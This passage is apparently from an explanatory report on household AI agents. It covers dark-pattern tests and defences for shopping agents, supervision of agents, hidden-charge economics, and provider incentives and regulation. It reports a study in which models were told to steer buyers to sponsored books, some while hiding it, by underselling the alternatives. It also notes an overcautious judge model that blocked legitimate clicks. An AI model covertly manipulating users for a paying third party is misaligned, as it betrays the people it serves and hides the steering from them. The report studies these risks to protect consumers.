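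Changing how an agent works has had more effect. Li and colleagues made the agent write down the user's requirements before it started browsing, and gave it a tool to check, before paying, whether it had searched enough and settled every important fact. In the large catalogue, this raised Sol's score from 0% to 80%, whereas putting similar advice in its instructions raised it only to 13%. Most of the gain came from the checking tool. The agent took about 2.6 times as long, which hardly matters if the user isn't waiting for it, but the extra computing costs money.

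In *Don't Click That*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model, the judge, to approve or block each click, penalising it ten times as heavily for approving a deceptive click as for blocking a good one. They report that this made agents 53.8% less susceptible to deceptive designs. One agent went from falling for 23.5% of them to 1.5%, and its task success rate rose from 43.5% to 58%. With a smaller model as the judge, the same agent fell for none, but its success rate dropped to 35.5% because the judge had become too cautious. All the agents in these tests used small models.

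Blocking a click doesn't help when the agent needs to make that click but should change something on the page first. If a shop has added a warranty to the cart unasked, Nora's agent still needs to press "check out", but should remove the warranty first. Yang and colleagues built a defence called Veer that looks for unwanted consequences like this before each action, changes the page to prevent them and confirms that the change worked. On TrickyArena, it cut susceptibility from 29.5% to 4.5% for single manipulative patterns and from 54.4% to 14.7% where several appeared together.

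Yang and colleagues also tested part of Zhang and colleagues' method, using the written lessons from past mistakes but not the trained judge. With only the lessons, the agent fell for 34.1% of single patterns, slightly more than with no defence. A defence that works in its inventors' test may therefore do little elsewhere. Veer itself has not yet been tested against sellers who know how it works.

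### What watching the agent adds

A household can also guard against manipulative designs by watching the agent work. Tang and colleagues tested this with 16 dark patterns on 16 imitation websites. They first tested six agents working alone, and all six resisted urgency, scarcity, popularity claims and shaming. OpenAI's Operator was the most careful, avoiding 11 of the patterns and stopping to ask the user about the other five.

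Then 22 people did eight of the tasks themselves and supervised Operator on the other eight by watching a recording. They could pause it, let it run to show approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing. The researchers varied which tasks each person did alone, so roughly 11 people faced each pattern in each condition.

Tang and colleagues write that supervision made people less likely to fall for the pattern in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show an improvement in only ten. In four tasks, everybody avoided the pattern both alone and as supervisors. In the other two, supervisors did worse, but the groups were so small that one or two people could account for the difference. The largest improvement was for harmful default settings, which 33% of people avoided alone and 80% as supervisors. For trick questions, the figures were 45% and 82%.

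Operator was responsible for some of the supervisors' success. On the 11 patterns it had avoided by itself, supervisors succeeded 98% of the time on average, but they had little to correct. The five patterns that made Operator stop and ask are a better test of what people add. Supervisors avoided these 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. People mostly looked carefully when the agent asked them something, so its questions probably accounted for much of the improvement. Skipping a task also counted as avoiding the pattern, even though the errand was left undone.

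Outcomes improved, but people noticed fewer dark patterns. They reported seeing none in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent chose. "I did not even see other ones," one participant said. Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the site and realised they might be too small.

Watching was also tiring. The screen showed the agent's plan beside its actions, and eight people described switching back and forth and missing things. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had done something, for instance whether it had picked the cheapest product. Outcome control rose while part of supervisory control fell, even though these people had nothing to do but watch. At home, hardly anyone would watch a recording of an agent making a routine purchase.

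### What happens to prices when more customers notice

If agents do learn to notice hidden charges, sellers will lose income and adjust their prices. The standard account of such charges is *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), by the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson. Its model divides customers into those who overlook a hidden charge and those who expect it and avoid it.

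Suppose that a year of broadband costs a company $300 per customer to provide, including a normal profit. The contract contains a $100 charge that customers can avoid by making a phone call, which takes $20 worth of their time. Six in ten customers overlook the charge and pay it. This brings in an average of $60 per customer, which competition forces the company to pass on by lowering its advertised price to $240. Inattentive customers pay $340 and subsidise the attentive ones, who pay $240 and spend $20 worth of time on the call.

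An honest competitor could advertise $300 with no hidden charge, but it would struggle to win customers because inattentive ones think they are already paying only $240. If the competitor explains the hidden charge to them, they learn how to avoid it and get the $240 deal for $260, which is still less than $300. Gabaix and Laibson use this result to explain why competition doesn't eliminate hidden charges.

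Now suppose that agents spread, and that an agent can avoid the charge with only $2 worth of trouble.

| Inattentive customers, out of ten | Trouble of avoiding the charge | Advertised price | Attentive customer's total | Inattentive customer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $20 | $240 | $260 | $340 |
| 3 | $2 | $270 | $272 | $370 |
| 1 | $2 | $290 | $292 | $390 |

If agents make half of the inattentive customers attentive, the total those customers pay falls from $340 to $272. Customers who were already attentive pay $12 more than before, because fewer inattentive customers are left to subsidise them. Those who remain inattentive pay $30 more, and that increase grows as agents spread.

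It might seem that the hidden charge would disappear once most customers had agents, but cheap avoidance helps to keep it alive. If *m* is the share of inattentive customers and *e* the trouble of avoiding the charge, an attentive customer's total is

300 − 100*m* + *e*

and she prefers the honest $300 offer only if *m* is smaller than *e*/100. When avoiding the charge costs $20 of effort, honest pricing wins once fewer than 20% of customers are inattentive. When it costs $2, that share has to fall below 2%.

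The arithmetic assumes that competition passes all the hidden income on to customers. A company with few competitors might have been keeping much of it, and agents would then cut its profits more than they raised its prices. An agent also counts as attentive in this arithmetic only if it sees the charge. When Li and colleagues showed part of a product's cost only on the product's own page, the middle GPT-5.6 model chose that product over the best one in 35 of 60 runs. A household with such an agent pays the same price as an inattentive customer while believing it is protected.

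Most of today's adopters already watch their spending, so advertised prices would rise later, if agents reached people who had been overpaying. The rise would hurt people who still had no agent the most, perhaps because they had no suitable device or didn't want software reading their email.

### Keeping agents out

A seller can also protect this income by making hidden charges harder for agents to avoid, most simply by blocking agents from its site. Websites have other reasons to block automated visitors, including fraud and the cost of serving them, so a block alone is not evidence of bad intent.

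In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) visited 555 merchant sites with software that openly identified itself as automated. The software could not read 105 of the home pages (19%). The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retail and 43% for the 35 travel sites. They also assessed four large merchants in detail, and three of them blocked the software at the pages with their offers. An agent that works inside its owner's ordinary browser may get further because it looks like any other visitor. This gives agents' developers a reason not to identify them as automated.

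Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet assistant shops on Amazon from inside users' own accounts. The dispute was partly about Comet not identifying itself as an agent. A court temporarily barred Comet from Amazon in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026).

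The appeals court thought Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity's tool had "accessed" Amazon's servers in breach of computer hacking law (Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). In the court's view, it is the user who accesses the site, through the agent (Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026)). The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026)). Amazon asked for reconsideration, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

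The reasoning matters more to households than the companies' dispute does, because if the user is the one visiting the site, sending an agent is a way of exercising a right she already has. But the rulings concern a temporary ban and don't settle the lawsuit. Refusing to bar Comet also doesn't require Amazon to make its pages work for agents. Even without a court order, a shop can still stop an agent with a puzzle that only people can solve.

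### Pages that agents can read but not use

An agent that can access a site may still not find the information it needs. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues describe a resort whose page gave a nightly rate and said that it included a mandatory charge, but didn't mention tax. An agent with a fixed budget couldn't tell from the page whether the stay was affordable. Their software could work out the full price at only 18 of 330 online stores, though some of the stores had refused the software. They call the study a pilot and don't claim that these gaps cause losses.

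Missing totals aren't always illegal or deliberate. A US rule has required total prices for short stays and event tickets since May 2025, but it lets sellers leave out government charges and shipping until just before the customer agrees to pay. People find the full price by going to the checkout. An agent can do the same if its owner has told it to stop there when the total is unclear. An agent that prioritizes finishing the task is more likely to go ahead with the purchase.

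### Winning agents over

Sellers may profit more from attracting agents than from excluding them. Li and colleagues moved a product that wasn't the best choice from its normal place to a sponsored slot near the top of the results, without changing the product itself. In its normal place, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. In the sponsored slot, they looked at it in every run and bought it in 48. If real agents behave like this, sellers could increase sales by paying for sponsored slots.

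Claimed discounts can work too. In one of Cuvin and colleagues' examples, two air fryers both cost $882.90, but the page said that one of them had been reduced from $1,669.99. The agent took this as a sign of better value. People fall for the same trick, so sellers may not need to write new offers for agents at all. (An agent's own provider can steer it as well, which is the subject of the next section.)

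Some companies are building checkouts for agents. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for example, a shop signs the cart it is offering, and the user's instructions to the agent are signed too. These records are useful in a dispute, but they don't prove that the cart matched what the person asked for. They also exist only where a shop has adopted the system.

### Who pays when an agent is fooled?

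Suppose Nora asks her agent to book a hotel, and it leaves a box ticked that adds $60 of travel insurance. If the hotel won't refund her, she may dispute the charge with her bank.

If Nora's agent used her Wells Fargo debit card, her liability depends first on Regulation E, a federal rule for American banks. When a thief uses her card, the rule limits her loss to $50, provided she reports the theft within two business days of learning about it. The limit doesn't apply if she gave someone the card and permission to use it, and that person went beyond what she allowed. The rule's official commentary gives the examples of a family member or co-worker. Nora is liable for everything such a person spends until she tells the bank that they no longer have her permission.

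The rule applies to a "person", and lawyers can argue about whether and how that covers software. By analogy, though, Nora would bear the loss if her agent overreached, not the bank. Wells Fargo can offer its customers more protection than the rule does, but its terms can't take away rights that federal law gives them. A term making customers responsible for their agents would change little in the case of the $60 insurance, because Nora would already bear that loss. It would matter more if a criminal had hijacked the agent, because Nora never gave the criminal permission to spend anything.

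If Nora withdraws permission by switching off payments in the agent's app, she has told the agent's provider but not the bank. Until she tells the bank too, she may remain liable for a payment that still goes through.

A credit card gives her somewhat better protection, because she can also dispute a charge for goods or services she didn't accept. She would then need to show what the agent agreed to. Unless the hotel uses one of the new signed checkouts, her agent may have the only record of what the page displayed.

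## Whose interests does the agent serve?

Sellers can influence an agent only through what it reads on their pages or hears from their staff. The company that provides the agent writes its instructions, picks the model it runs on and decides which offers it looks at first, so it can steer the agent far more easily than a seller can. The company's incentive to do so depends largely on how it makes money.

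### How providers earn money

A provider's simplest source of income is a subscription, such as Muse's plans at $20 and $100 a month. The provider earns the same whichever broadband company a household ends up with, so it has no reason to favour one. But because it pays for computing out of a flat fee, it profits most from subscribers who rarely ask for anything, and it has a reason to limit the agent's work on each task. In Li and colleagues' large-catalogue test, an agent that had to check its own search chose far better products but took about 2.6 times as long, which would add to the provider's computing bill.

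Some bill-negotiation services take a share of what they save. The household pays nothing if the agent fails, which suits people who can't tell in advance how good it is. But the fee rewards only savings that appear on a bill. An agent could earn the fee by switching the couple in the first section to a car policy with a lower premium and a higher deductible, or by letting a price rise go through and then negotiating it away.

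When a provider works on commission, sellers pay it for each customer its agent brings them. It earns most from the sellers that pay the highest commissions, and nothing when the agent advises a household to keep what it has. Advertisers pay for attention, so a provider that depends on them gains by showing people offers whether or not they need anything. Household data is also worth money, mainly for targeting advertisements, so a provider that profits from it gains by connecting more accounts than the work requires and keeping records longer than necessary.

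Meta makes most of its money from advertising and gives Muse away to most users. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) points out that language models are expensive to run and that usage is growing faster than revenue, which makes advertising tempting for any provider. Meta therefore has a motive to make Muse favour advertisers, but that isn't evidence that Muse does so.

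### One broadband bill, two fee schemes

Suppose the couple's broadband has cost $80 a month since the March price rise, and their agent finds three options. Their current company will charge $60 a month for a year, then $80 again. Company A charges $65 a month for two years and pays agents no commission. Company B charges $72 a month for two years and pays a $100 commission. The table compares an agent provider that takes 40% of the first year's savings with one that earns only commissions. All the numbers are invented.

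| Option | Couple's saving over two years, before any fee | Provider earns from a 40% share | Provider earns from commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, with the one-year discount | $240 | $96 | $0 |
| Switch to company A | $360 | $72 | $0 |
| Switch to company B | $192 | $38 | $100 |

Company A is the best deal for the couple under both schemes, but neither provider earns the most by recommending it. The provider paid from savings earns most from the one-year discount, and the one paid by commission earns most from company B. Neither would have to lie, because both options lower the bill.

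The worse advice happens to leave the couple with more money. They would keep $144 of the discount after the 40% fee, whereas company B saves them $192 with no fee. A provider that charges a $20 monthly subscription has no reason to hide company A, but two years of that subscription cost $480, so the provider has to save them money elsewhere as well.

The provider that takes its fee from savings could also negotiate again when the discount ends. If it won another $20 off, the couple would keep $288 over the two years, the same as if they had switched to company A and paid the fee once. The provider would earn $192 instead of $72.

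### Can a provider steer people without their noticing?

Salvi and colleagues tested this in January and February 2026 with 2,012 American e-book readers, who each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". Some people used an ordinary search page, and others chatted with one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one chat group, the sponsored books simply came first. In the other three, the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.

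The detection score in the table is the fraction of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
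| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random picking would give about 20%. Chatting made little difference by itself, and most of the effect came from the instruction to persuade. The warning and labels lowered the rate by less than six points, a difference that could be due to chance.

The transcripts suggest why labels had so little effect. The models praised the sponsored books, but they also added caveats to the other books or described them in a flat sentence or two. A label on one book doesn't show readers that the model has undersold the other four. These two ways of underselling were the techniques most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book, but the researchers didn't vary the techniques, so this is only a correlation.

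The harm from this steering is harder to judge. After choosing, participants could swap their book for $1, and 61% to 70% of each group did. Salvi and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that persuasion produced real conviction. The rates could also mean that most participants didn't much care which book they got, in which case they would be easy to steer and steering would do them little harm. People would probably resist more when choosing car insurance, but many care roughly as much about their broadband company as these participants did about their books.

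The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the dollar again. In the persuasion groups, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it the first time. Under the test suggested in the section on inattention, which is whether a person would object on finding out, some of these readers had lost control of the choice, but most apparently hadn't.

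They all made the final choice themselves, however. When an agent decides as well as recommends, its provider doesn't need to persuade anybody.

### What agents choose when left to decide

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, studied agents that make the decision. They built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four, and told the agent to pick whatever would suit a typical person. In 500 random arrangements for each of eight kinds of product, they shuffled the positions and varied the prices, ratings and tags. They then fitted a model in which each product *j* has a score *U*ⱼ, and the agent picks it with probability

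exp(*U*ⱼ) / (exp(*U*₁) + … + exp(*U*₈))

The score adds up the effects of price, rating, number of reviews, tags and position. For GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, the top row added 1.045 to a product's score and the first column added 1.122. If position had no effect, eight identical products would each have a 12.5% chance of being picked. These estimates imply that GPT-4.1 would pick the top-left one 37% of the time and the bottom-right one 4%. Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to pick products in the middle columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash those on the right. Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference.

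Allouah and colleagues varied tag and position separately and found that agents were less likely to buy products with a "Sponsored" tag. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that agents strongly favoured a product in a sponsored slot, but that slot also moved the product near the top of the page. Agents may avoid products with the tag while still favouring the positions that sponsors pay for. A provider that arranges the offers its own agent sees could give products those positions without tagging them.

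What a household buys also depends on which model its provider uses. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one particular fitness watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for the other two models. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row, and its purchases shifted substantially between products. A household whose agent ran on that model would have started buying different things even though its own preferences had not changed.

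Nobody designed these quirks of 2025 models to make money, and Salvi and colleagues wrote the sales instructions themselves. So the two experiments show that a provider could steer its customers and that many wouldn't notice, but not that any real provider has done so. Detecting that would require comparing the same live agent's recommendations before and after a seller starts paying.

### Settings, memory and the agent's own fee

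A provider can also influence a household through the agent's default settings. The provider chooses which shop the agent searches first, what counts as a low-risk task, and how long to keep records. Users can change these defaults, but many probably won't, just as most automatically enrolled employees in Madrian and Shea's study kept the default contribution rate.

When Muse launched in Britain on 24 November 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) said suppliers must make it easy for people to control what an agent can access and how much it does alone. It also urged customers to check their settings when they sign up and regularly afterwards. That is good advice, but the people who lose most through inattention probably won't follow it, so they depend on the starting settings. If an agent starts in its most limited mode, someone who never opens the settings at least stays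 in that mode, though they will have more approval prompts to answer.

The agent's memory also makes it harder for the household to leave the provider. After a year, the agent may have learned that Nora's partner won't change garages and that the family flies only from the nearest airport. If the couple can't transfer that memory to a rival, they would have to teach a new agent everything again and reconnect every account. Suppose this would take $120 worth of their time. Switching would then pay for itself within a year only if the rival's service were worth at least $10 a month more to them. Being steered to company B instead of company A costs them $7 a month, so even if they found out, that alone wouldn't make switching worthwhile. They keep formal control because they can leave at any time, but the longer they stay, the more they would have to reteach.

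A paid agent is itself a subscription, and the household may not be reviewing it. An instruction to cancel anything unused for sixty days won't catch it, because the agent runs every day. With the average attentiveness in the card data, a household that no longer wants a $20-a-month plan can expect to pay about $91 before cancelling. If relying on the agent to spot unwanted charges had lowered the household's own monthly chance of noticing to 5%, it could expect to pay $380. A provider could prevent much of this by including its own fee in every list of subscriptions it sends, next to what the agent has saved since the last list, but a provider that charges a flat fee has little reason to do so.

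### The British regulators' position

The CMA considered the arguments for and against household agents in *Agentic AI and consumers*, published on 9 March 2026. Its first argument in favour is that agents could save people the time and thought it takes to compare tariffs, switch companies, manage subscriptions and pursue complaints. This work is hardest for households with little time or confidence. An agent could do it continuously in the background, find better deals, and warn people before a price goes up. The card data support part of this case, since the least attentive subscribers had the most to gain.

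However, the CMA warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant". It could steer people towards products that earn more for somebody else, and this would be harder to notice the more closely the agent tailors its advice to each person. The CMA also warns that users could defer to the agent too readily and become less able to scrutinise it or step in. It presents both the benefits and the risks as possible, without estimating the size of either, and calls the longer-term possibilities highly uncertain.

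The paper's most useful pages for a household describe a hypothetical agent that monitors subscriptions, looks for cheaper utilities and insurance, and switches or cancels services with the user's approval. The risks include hidden incentives, mistaken switches, and searches that cover only part of the market without the user knowing. The safeguards include having the agent disclose its incentives and affiliations and get confirmation before high-risk actions. The provider should also keep audit logs and make clear who is liable when the agent exceeds its instructions.

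A month later, Salvi and colleagues reported that more than half of the people who had both a warning and labels still chose a sponsored book, which is a reason to expect less from disclosure. Asking for confirmation has limits too. If the couple's agent asked them to approve company B, they would see a real saving of $8 a month and would probably say yes.

The CMA opposes sweeping new regulation, which it thinks could hold back innovation, and relies on Britain's existing consumer law. It says that it is likely to be unlawful for an agent to mislead, pressure or steer people in ways that harm their economic interests. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* tells businesses that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. After several weeks of talks with the CMA before the British launch, Meta changed Muse's terms and conditions to make them fairer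 to consumers.

One errand can fall under several regulators. If Muse phones an insurer and pays for a policy, that involves consumer law, financial rules, personal data and a phone network. On 30 October the CMA and the regulators for finance, data protection and communications issued a joint statement, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing rules apply to personal agents and how the four regulators will work together. Because it relies on existing law, the statement clarifies who is responsible but gives households no new right to a loyal agent.

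The DRCF (2026) then wrote to ministers on 16 November, setting out what the regulators expect of companies launching these products. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the DRCF's complaint that companies' engagement with the regulators "has not been consistently early or open". He adds that, as far as he knows, no senior figure in the British government has published a position on agents that use public services for people. Household paperwork involves many of these services, such as council tax and parking fines, and he argues that rules written for shopping shouldn't simply carry over to them.

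### The case for a duty of loyalty

Consumer law mostly forbids businesses to treat customers unfairly, but a duty of loyalty demands more. Someone who owes this duty must put the other person's interests first and can't profit from the position without that person's informed consent. A human broker who owed the couple loyalty could not have recommended company B without telling them about the $100, even if everything he said about company B was true.

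Human agents such as lawyers and estate agents have legal duties to their clients, and most people assume that an AI agent works for them in the same way. In the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, Sally Hubbard applies the law on these duties to software. She wants policymakers to decide whether an AI agent must serve its user or may serve the corporation that deploys it. In the United States, Senator Warner's office (2026) has drafted an AI AGENT Act that would require an agent with access to a person's email, shopping accounts and credit cards to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", roughly as a trustee would.

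Consumer Reports' *Building Consumer Agency* distinguishes agents that "work for you" from agents that "work on you", and argues that keeping an agent loyal will take technical and design guarantees as well as legal ones. One way to get an agent that works for consumers is for them, or an organisation that answers to them, to own it. Such an agent could operate without commissions, compare complaints from thousands of households, and organise those households to act together.

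Consumer Reports' project with Stanford is not yet ready to replace Muse. Its plan starts with product research, because that needs no access to anyone's accounts, followed by feedback and account enquiries, then purchases and returns. Negotiation comes later, so at first its agent couldn't have got Lindsey his cheaper subscription. Changing who owns an agent also doesn't remove its model's quirks, so even one run by a scrupulous charity could still favour whatever is in the top-left corner.

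### Objections

An agent that is loyal to its user has to be paid for. The couple save $192 on broadband with a free agent that steers them to company B, and nothing without an agent. A strict rule ending commissions would therefore make them poorer if they then went without one. The people most likely to go without an agent are those for whom $20 a month is a lot, and some of them are losing the most to forgotten charges.

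Requiring equal commissions could remove much of the conflict. If every broadband company had to pay the agent's provider the same $50 for a new customer, the provider would have no reason to prefer company B to company A. It would still gain, though, by telling people to switch when they should stay. Requiring providers to pass commissions on to customers would remove that incentive too, but they would then need another source of income.

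Critics also call the duty vague, and they are partly right. If Nora wants the cheapest car insurance and her partner wants to keep their garage, it isn't obvious which of them a loyal agent should obey. It also isn't clear whether the agent should carry out an instruction it predicts they will regret. Courts have worked through such questions for trustees and lawyers, who usually know the people they serve, but an agent's provider may serve ten million people, too many to know individually.

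A narrower duty not to let sellers' payments change the agent's recommendations would be easier to enforce. A regulator could test this much as Salvi and colleagues did, by randomly choosing which sellers pay and seeing whether the advice changes. This test would catch the commission in the broadband example, but not a subscription provider that saves money by having its agent stop searching after the first page.

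The last objection is that competition makes a legal duty unnecessary, because people will leave an agent that serves them badly. Consumer Reports itself predicts that nobody will trust an agent that doesn't have their best interests at heart. Both the CMA and Senator Warner's office want to make it easier for rival agents to compete, and the CMA considers it essential that people can move their data. If the couple could take their agent's memory with them, much of the $120 cost of leaving would disappear.

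But people leave only if they notice something wrong. When the models in the book experiment tried to persuade people without hiding it, only 22% reported any bias, and people who had chatted with a model were more satisfied than those who had used the search page. An agent that missed flights would lose customers long before one that cost its users $7 a month. A free agent also looks cheaper than a loyal one at $20, much as rivals with hidden charges looked cheaper than Gabaix and Laibson's honest broadband company. Independent testers could help by publishing how each agent's advice changes when sellers pay. Most people would never run such a test themselves, but a newspaper headline about the results could reach millions of them.

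## What happened to household attention when payments and switching were automated before?

Muse launched only in September 2026, so nobody can know yet whether its users will still be checking its work in 2030. But economists have for years followed households that use simpler forms of ongoing delegation, such as direct debits, electronic toll tags and energy-switching services. For tolls, they have also recorded how the authorities that set the price behaved once drivers stopped checking what they were charged.

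People were wary of automated payments at first, much as they are of agents now. *You've Been Using Agent-Like Capabilities for Decades*, from the newsletter Consumer Decoded, reports that Wells Fargo introduced online bill payment in 1995, but only 13% of internet users paid bills online by 1998. People worried about overdrafts, late payments and losing control. Automation mostly prevents late payments, but the evidence on control is more mixed.

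### Electricity bills that nobody opens

People who pay their electricity bills by hand see the amount each time, while people who pay automatically can go years without looking. Sexton (2015), in *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects*, tested whether this affects how much electricity people use.

Duke University's *Consumption Rises With Automated Bill Payment* (2015) reports that automatic payment increased electricity use by 4% to 6% among households and 8% among businesses. The study used billing records from 1994 to 2010 from Santee Cooper, a publicly owned utility in South Carolina, including more than 14 million monthly entries for households. It measured how use changed when customers began paying automatically and subtracted the change among customers who didn't, which removes any lasting difference between the two groups, such as house size.

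Sexton argues that people who don't see the bill act as though electricity were cheaper than it is. Results from another billing plan at the same utility fit this explanation. Budget billing spreads the cost of seasonal peaks evenly over the year, and low-income customers who chose it used 7% more electricity. They could still see what they paid each month, but a hot August no longer made that month's payment jump.

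The method can't rule out that some people set up automatic payment just as their use was about to rise, for example when a partner moved in. But if the estimate is right, each household is harmed less than it sounds, because it benefits from the extra electricity. Suppose a household with a $120 monthly bill uses 5% more because it acts as though the price were a quarter lower, and so spends $6 more. The first extra unit is worth nearly its full price to the household and the last is worth three-quarters of it, so the $6 buys about $5.25 worth of comfort. The household loses about 75 cents a month, which hardly justifies the effort of checking the bill.

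### Tolls after drivers stopped paying cash

That calculation holds the price fixed. Finkelstein (2009), in *E-ZTAX*, studied what happens when the price setter can respond to people's inattention. Electronic toll collection charges a driver's account as the car passes through, so the driver no longer counts out money. She obtained toll histories, covering 50 years on average, for 123 of the 183 publicly owned American roads, bridges and tunnels that charged tolls in 1985. By 2005, 87 of them had adopted electronic collection, at different times, so she could compare how tolls changed at each one before and after adoption.

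Drivers who paid tolls electronically knew much less about the price than those who paid cash. In 2007 Finkelstein surveyed 214 people who had taken the Massachusetts Turnpike to an antiques show. 62% of electronic payers said they didn't know what toll they had paid that day, compared with 2% of cash payers. When pressed to guess, 85% of electronic payers were wrong, compared with 31% of cash payers. An earlier survey of regular users of the crossings between New Jersey and New York found a smaller but still large gap, so the ignorance wasn't limited to people on an unusual trip.

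She estimates that once electronic payment reaches its usual level of about 60% of tolls, toll rates are 20% to 40% higher than they would have been with cash alone. This figure is partly a projection, because reaching that level takes about 14 years and she could observe only about six years of electronic collection at the average facility.

One detail of the surveys seems to contradict the explanation. Electronic payers who guessed wrong tended to guess too high, and people who overestimate a price ought to resist it more. Finkelstein's model accounts for this by separating the level of the price people have in mind from how far it moves when the real price does. If the toll is *τ*, a driver perceives

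*δ*₀ + *δ*₁*τ*

For a driver who pays full attention, *δ*₀ is 0 and *δ*₁ is 1. Suppose an inattentive driver has a *δ*₀ of $1 and a *δ*₁ of 0.5. She thinks a $1 toll is $1.50. When the toll rises to $1.50, she thinks it is $1.75. Her estimate is still too high, but she has registered only half of the increase. An authority deciding whether to raise the toll cares how she reacts to the increase.

Two further results suggest that the authorities responded to reduced attention. After electronic collection spread, toll increases reduced traffic less and so brought in more revenue. Their timing also became less closely tied to local elections, which suggests that raising tolls had become less politically damaging. Finkelstein considers other explanations for the higher tolls and finds them unlikely, although the authorities chose when to adopt the technology.

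The toll increase costs a commuter far more than 75 cents of wasted electricity. If a toll would have been $2.50 under cash collection, an increase of 20% to 40% adds 50 cents to $1 per trip, or $115 to $230 a year for one trip on each of 230 working days. Drivers who kept paying cash also paid the increase, since the cash toll was never lower than the electronic one. In Gabaix and Laibson's model of hidden charges, inattentive customers keep the price down for attentive ones, but here inattentive drivers raised it for everyone.

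Higher tolls bring the public some benefit. The money goes to public bodies, and as Finkelstein points out, a tax distorts people's behaviour less when they barely react to it. These defences wouldn't apply to a private company that raised its prices because customers had stopped checking them.

### Credit cards set to pay the minimum

A credit card customer must make a minimum payment each month, which in Britain is typically 1% of the balance plus interest and fees, or £5 if that is more. She can set up an automatic payment for the minimum, a fixed amount or the full balance, and can still pay extra by hand. Automating the minimum protects her from late fees without committing her to a larger payment she may not be able to afford.

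Automatic payment helps forgetful people. Gathergood, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Consumers Avoid Penalty Fees?*, found that late fees fall sharply in the first months after people get a new card, entirely because some of them switch to automatic payment after missing a bill. Those who keep paying by hand remain as likely to be charged again, although they have plenty of money available. The people who switched noticed a failure, decided to stop relying on memory, and gained outcome control by delegating.

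Others make no such decision. Wang, an economist at the University of Illinois, studied an American credit card run by a financial technology company. Automatic payment more than doubled the chance that a customer made the minimum payment, raising it by 20 to 29 percentage points. But a small nudge accounted for half of all enrolment, and people who enrolled when they opened the account tended to stay enrolled. Many of these customers gave the company lasting permission to take payments from their bank account because of a minor detail in how it asked.

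Sakaguchi, Stewart and colleagues (2021), in *Default Effects of Credit Card Minimum Payments*, examined what people stop doing once minimum payments are automatic. They used 2013 and 2014 data from British card issuers with 40% of the market. They matched 3,311 cards that switched to automatic minimum payments with similar cards that didn't, and followed both groups for six months before and after the switch.

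After people set up automatic minimum payments on their credit cards, missed payments fell from about 12% a month to 1%. But payments of exactly the minimum rose from about a fifth of all payments to more than half, because people stopped making the larger payments they used to make by hand. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that repayments fell by about 40%, or £148 a month on average, though the coefficient of −0.4 in their exponential model implies a fall of about a third. The lower repayments cost people considerably more in interest than they saved in late fees. In the researchers' simulation, cards that ever used the automatic minimum would have incurred about 20% less in interest and fees without it, a reduction equal to about 8% of all interest and fees in the market.

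Few of these customers switched back to paying by hand. They could pay extra whenever they liked, so they had little reason to cancel the automatic payment. Although they kept all their formal control, they mostly stopped using it.

### What happened when lenders hid the minimum

People may also set up automatic minimum payments because money is getting tight, in which case they would have paid less anyway. Sakaguchi and colleagues tried to address this with a second analysis, based on the spread of automatic payment among a cardholder's neighbours, and found a similar result. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority ran a randomised trial in 2017, which provides stronger evidence.

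*The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers to Pay Down Credit Card Debt* (Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 40,708 newly opened cards at a large lender. All the customers had chosen to set up automatic payment. Half saw the usual three options, and the other half saw a page without the option to pay the minimum. The researchers hoped that this second group would choose a fixed amount instead, which clears debt faster. At 18.9% interest, someone who owes £1,000 and makes no new purchases would take eighteen and a half years to pay it off with minimum payments, but about five years with a fixed £25 a month.

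The change led many customers to stop making automatic minimum payments, but after six months their debt had not measurably fallen. The share with automatic minimum payments dropped from 36.9% to 9.6%, and most of the difference came from customers choosing fixed amounts instead. Based on enrolment alone, the researchers would have expected debt to fall by about 4.5%.

Customers undid the change in several ways. Many chose fixed amounts only slightly above the minimum, and as their balances grew, the minimum rose to match those amounts. Those whose automatic payments increased made smaller manual payments. About 5% of customers no longer set up any automatic payment, and missed payments rose. Lack of cash best explains this. Among customers whose bank accounts the researchers could see, half had almost no money in them at some point in the three months before they opened the card.

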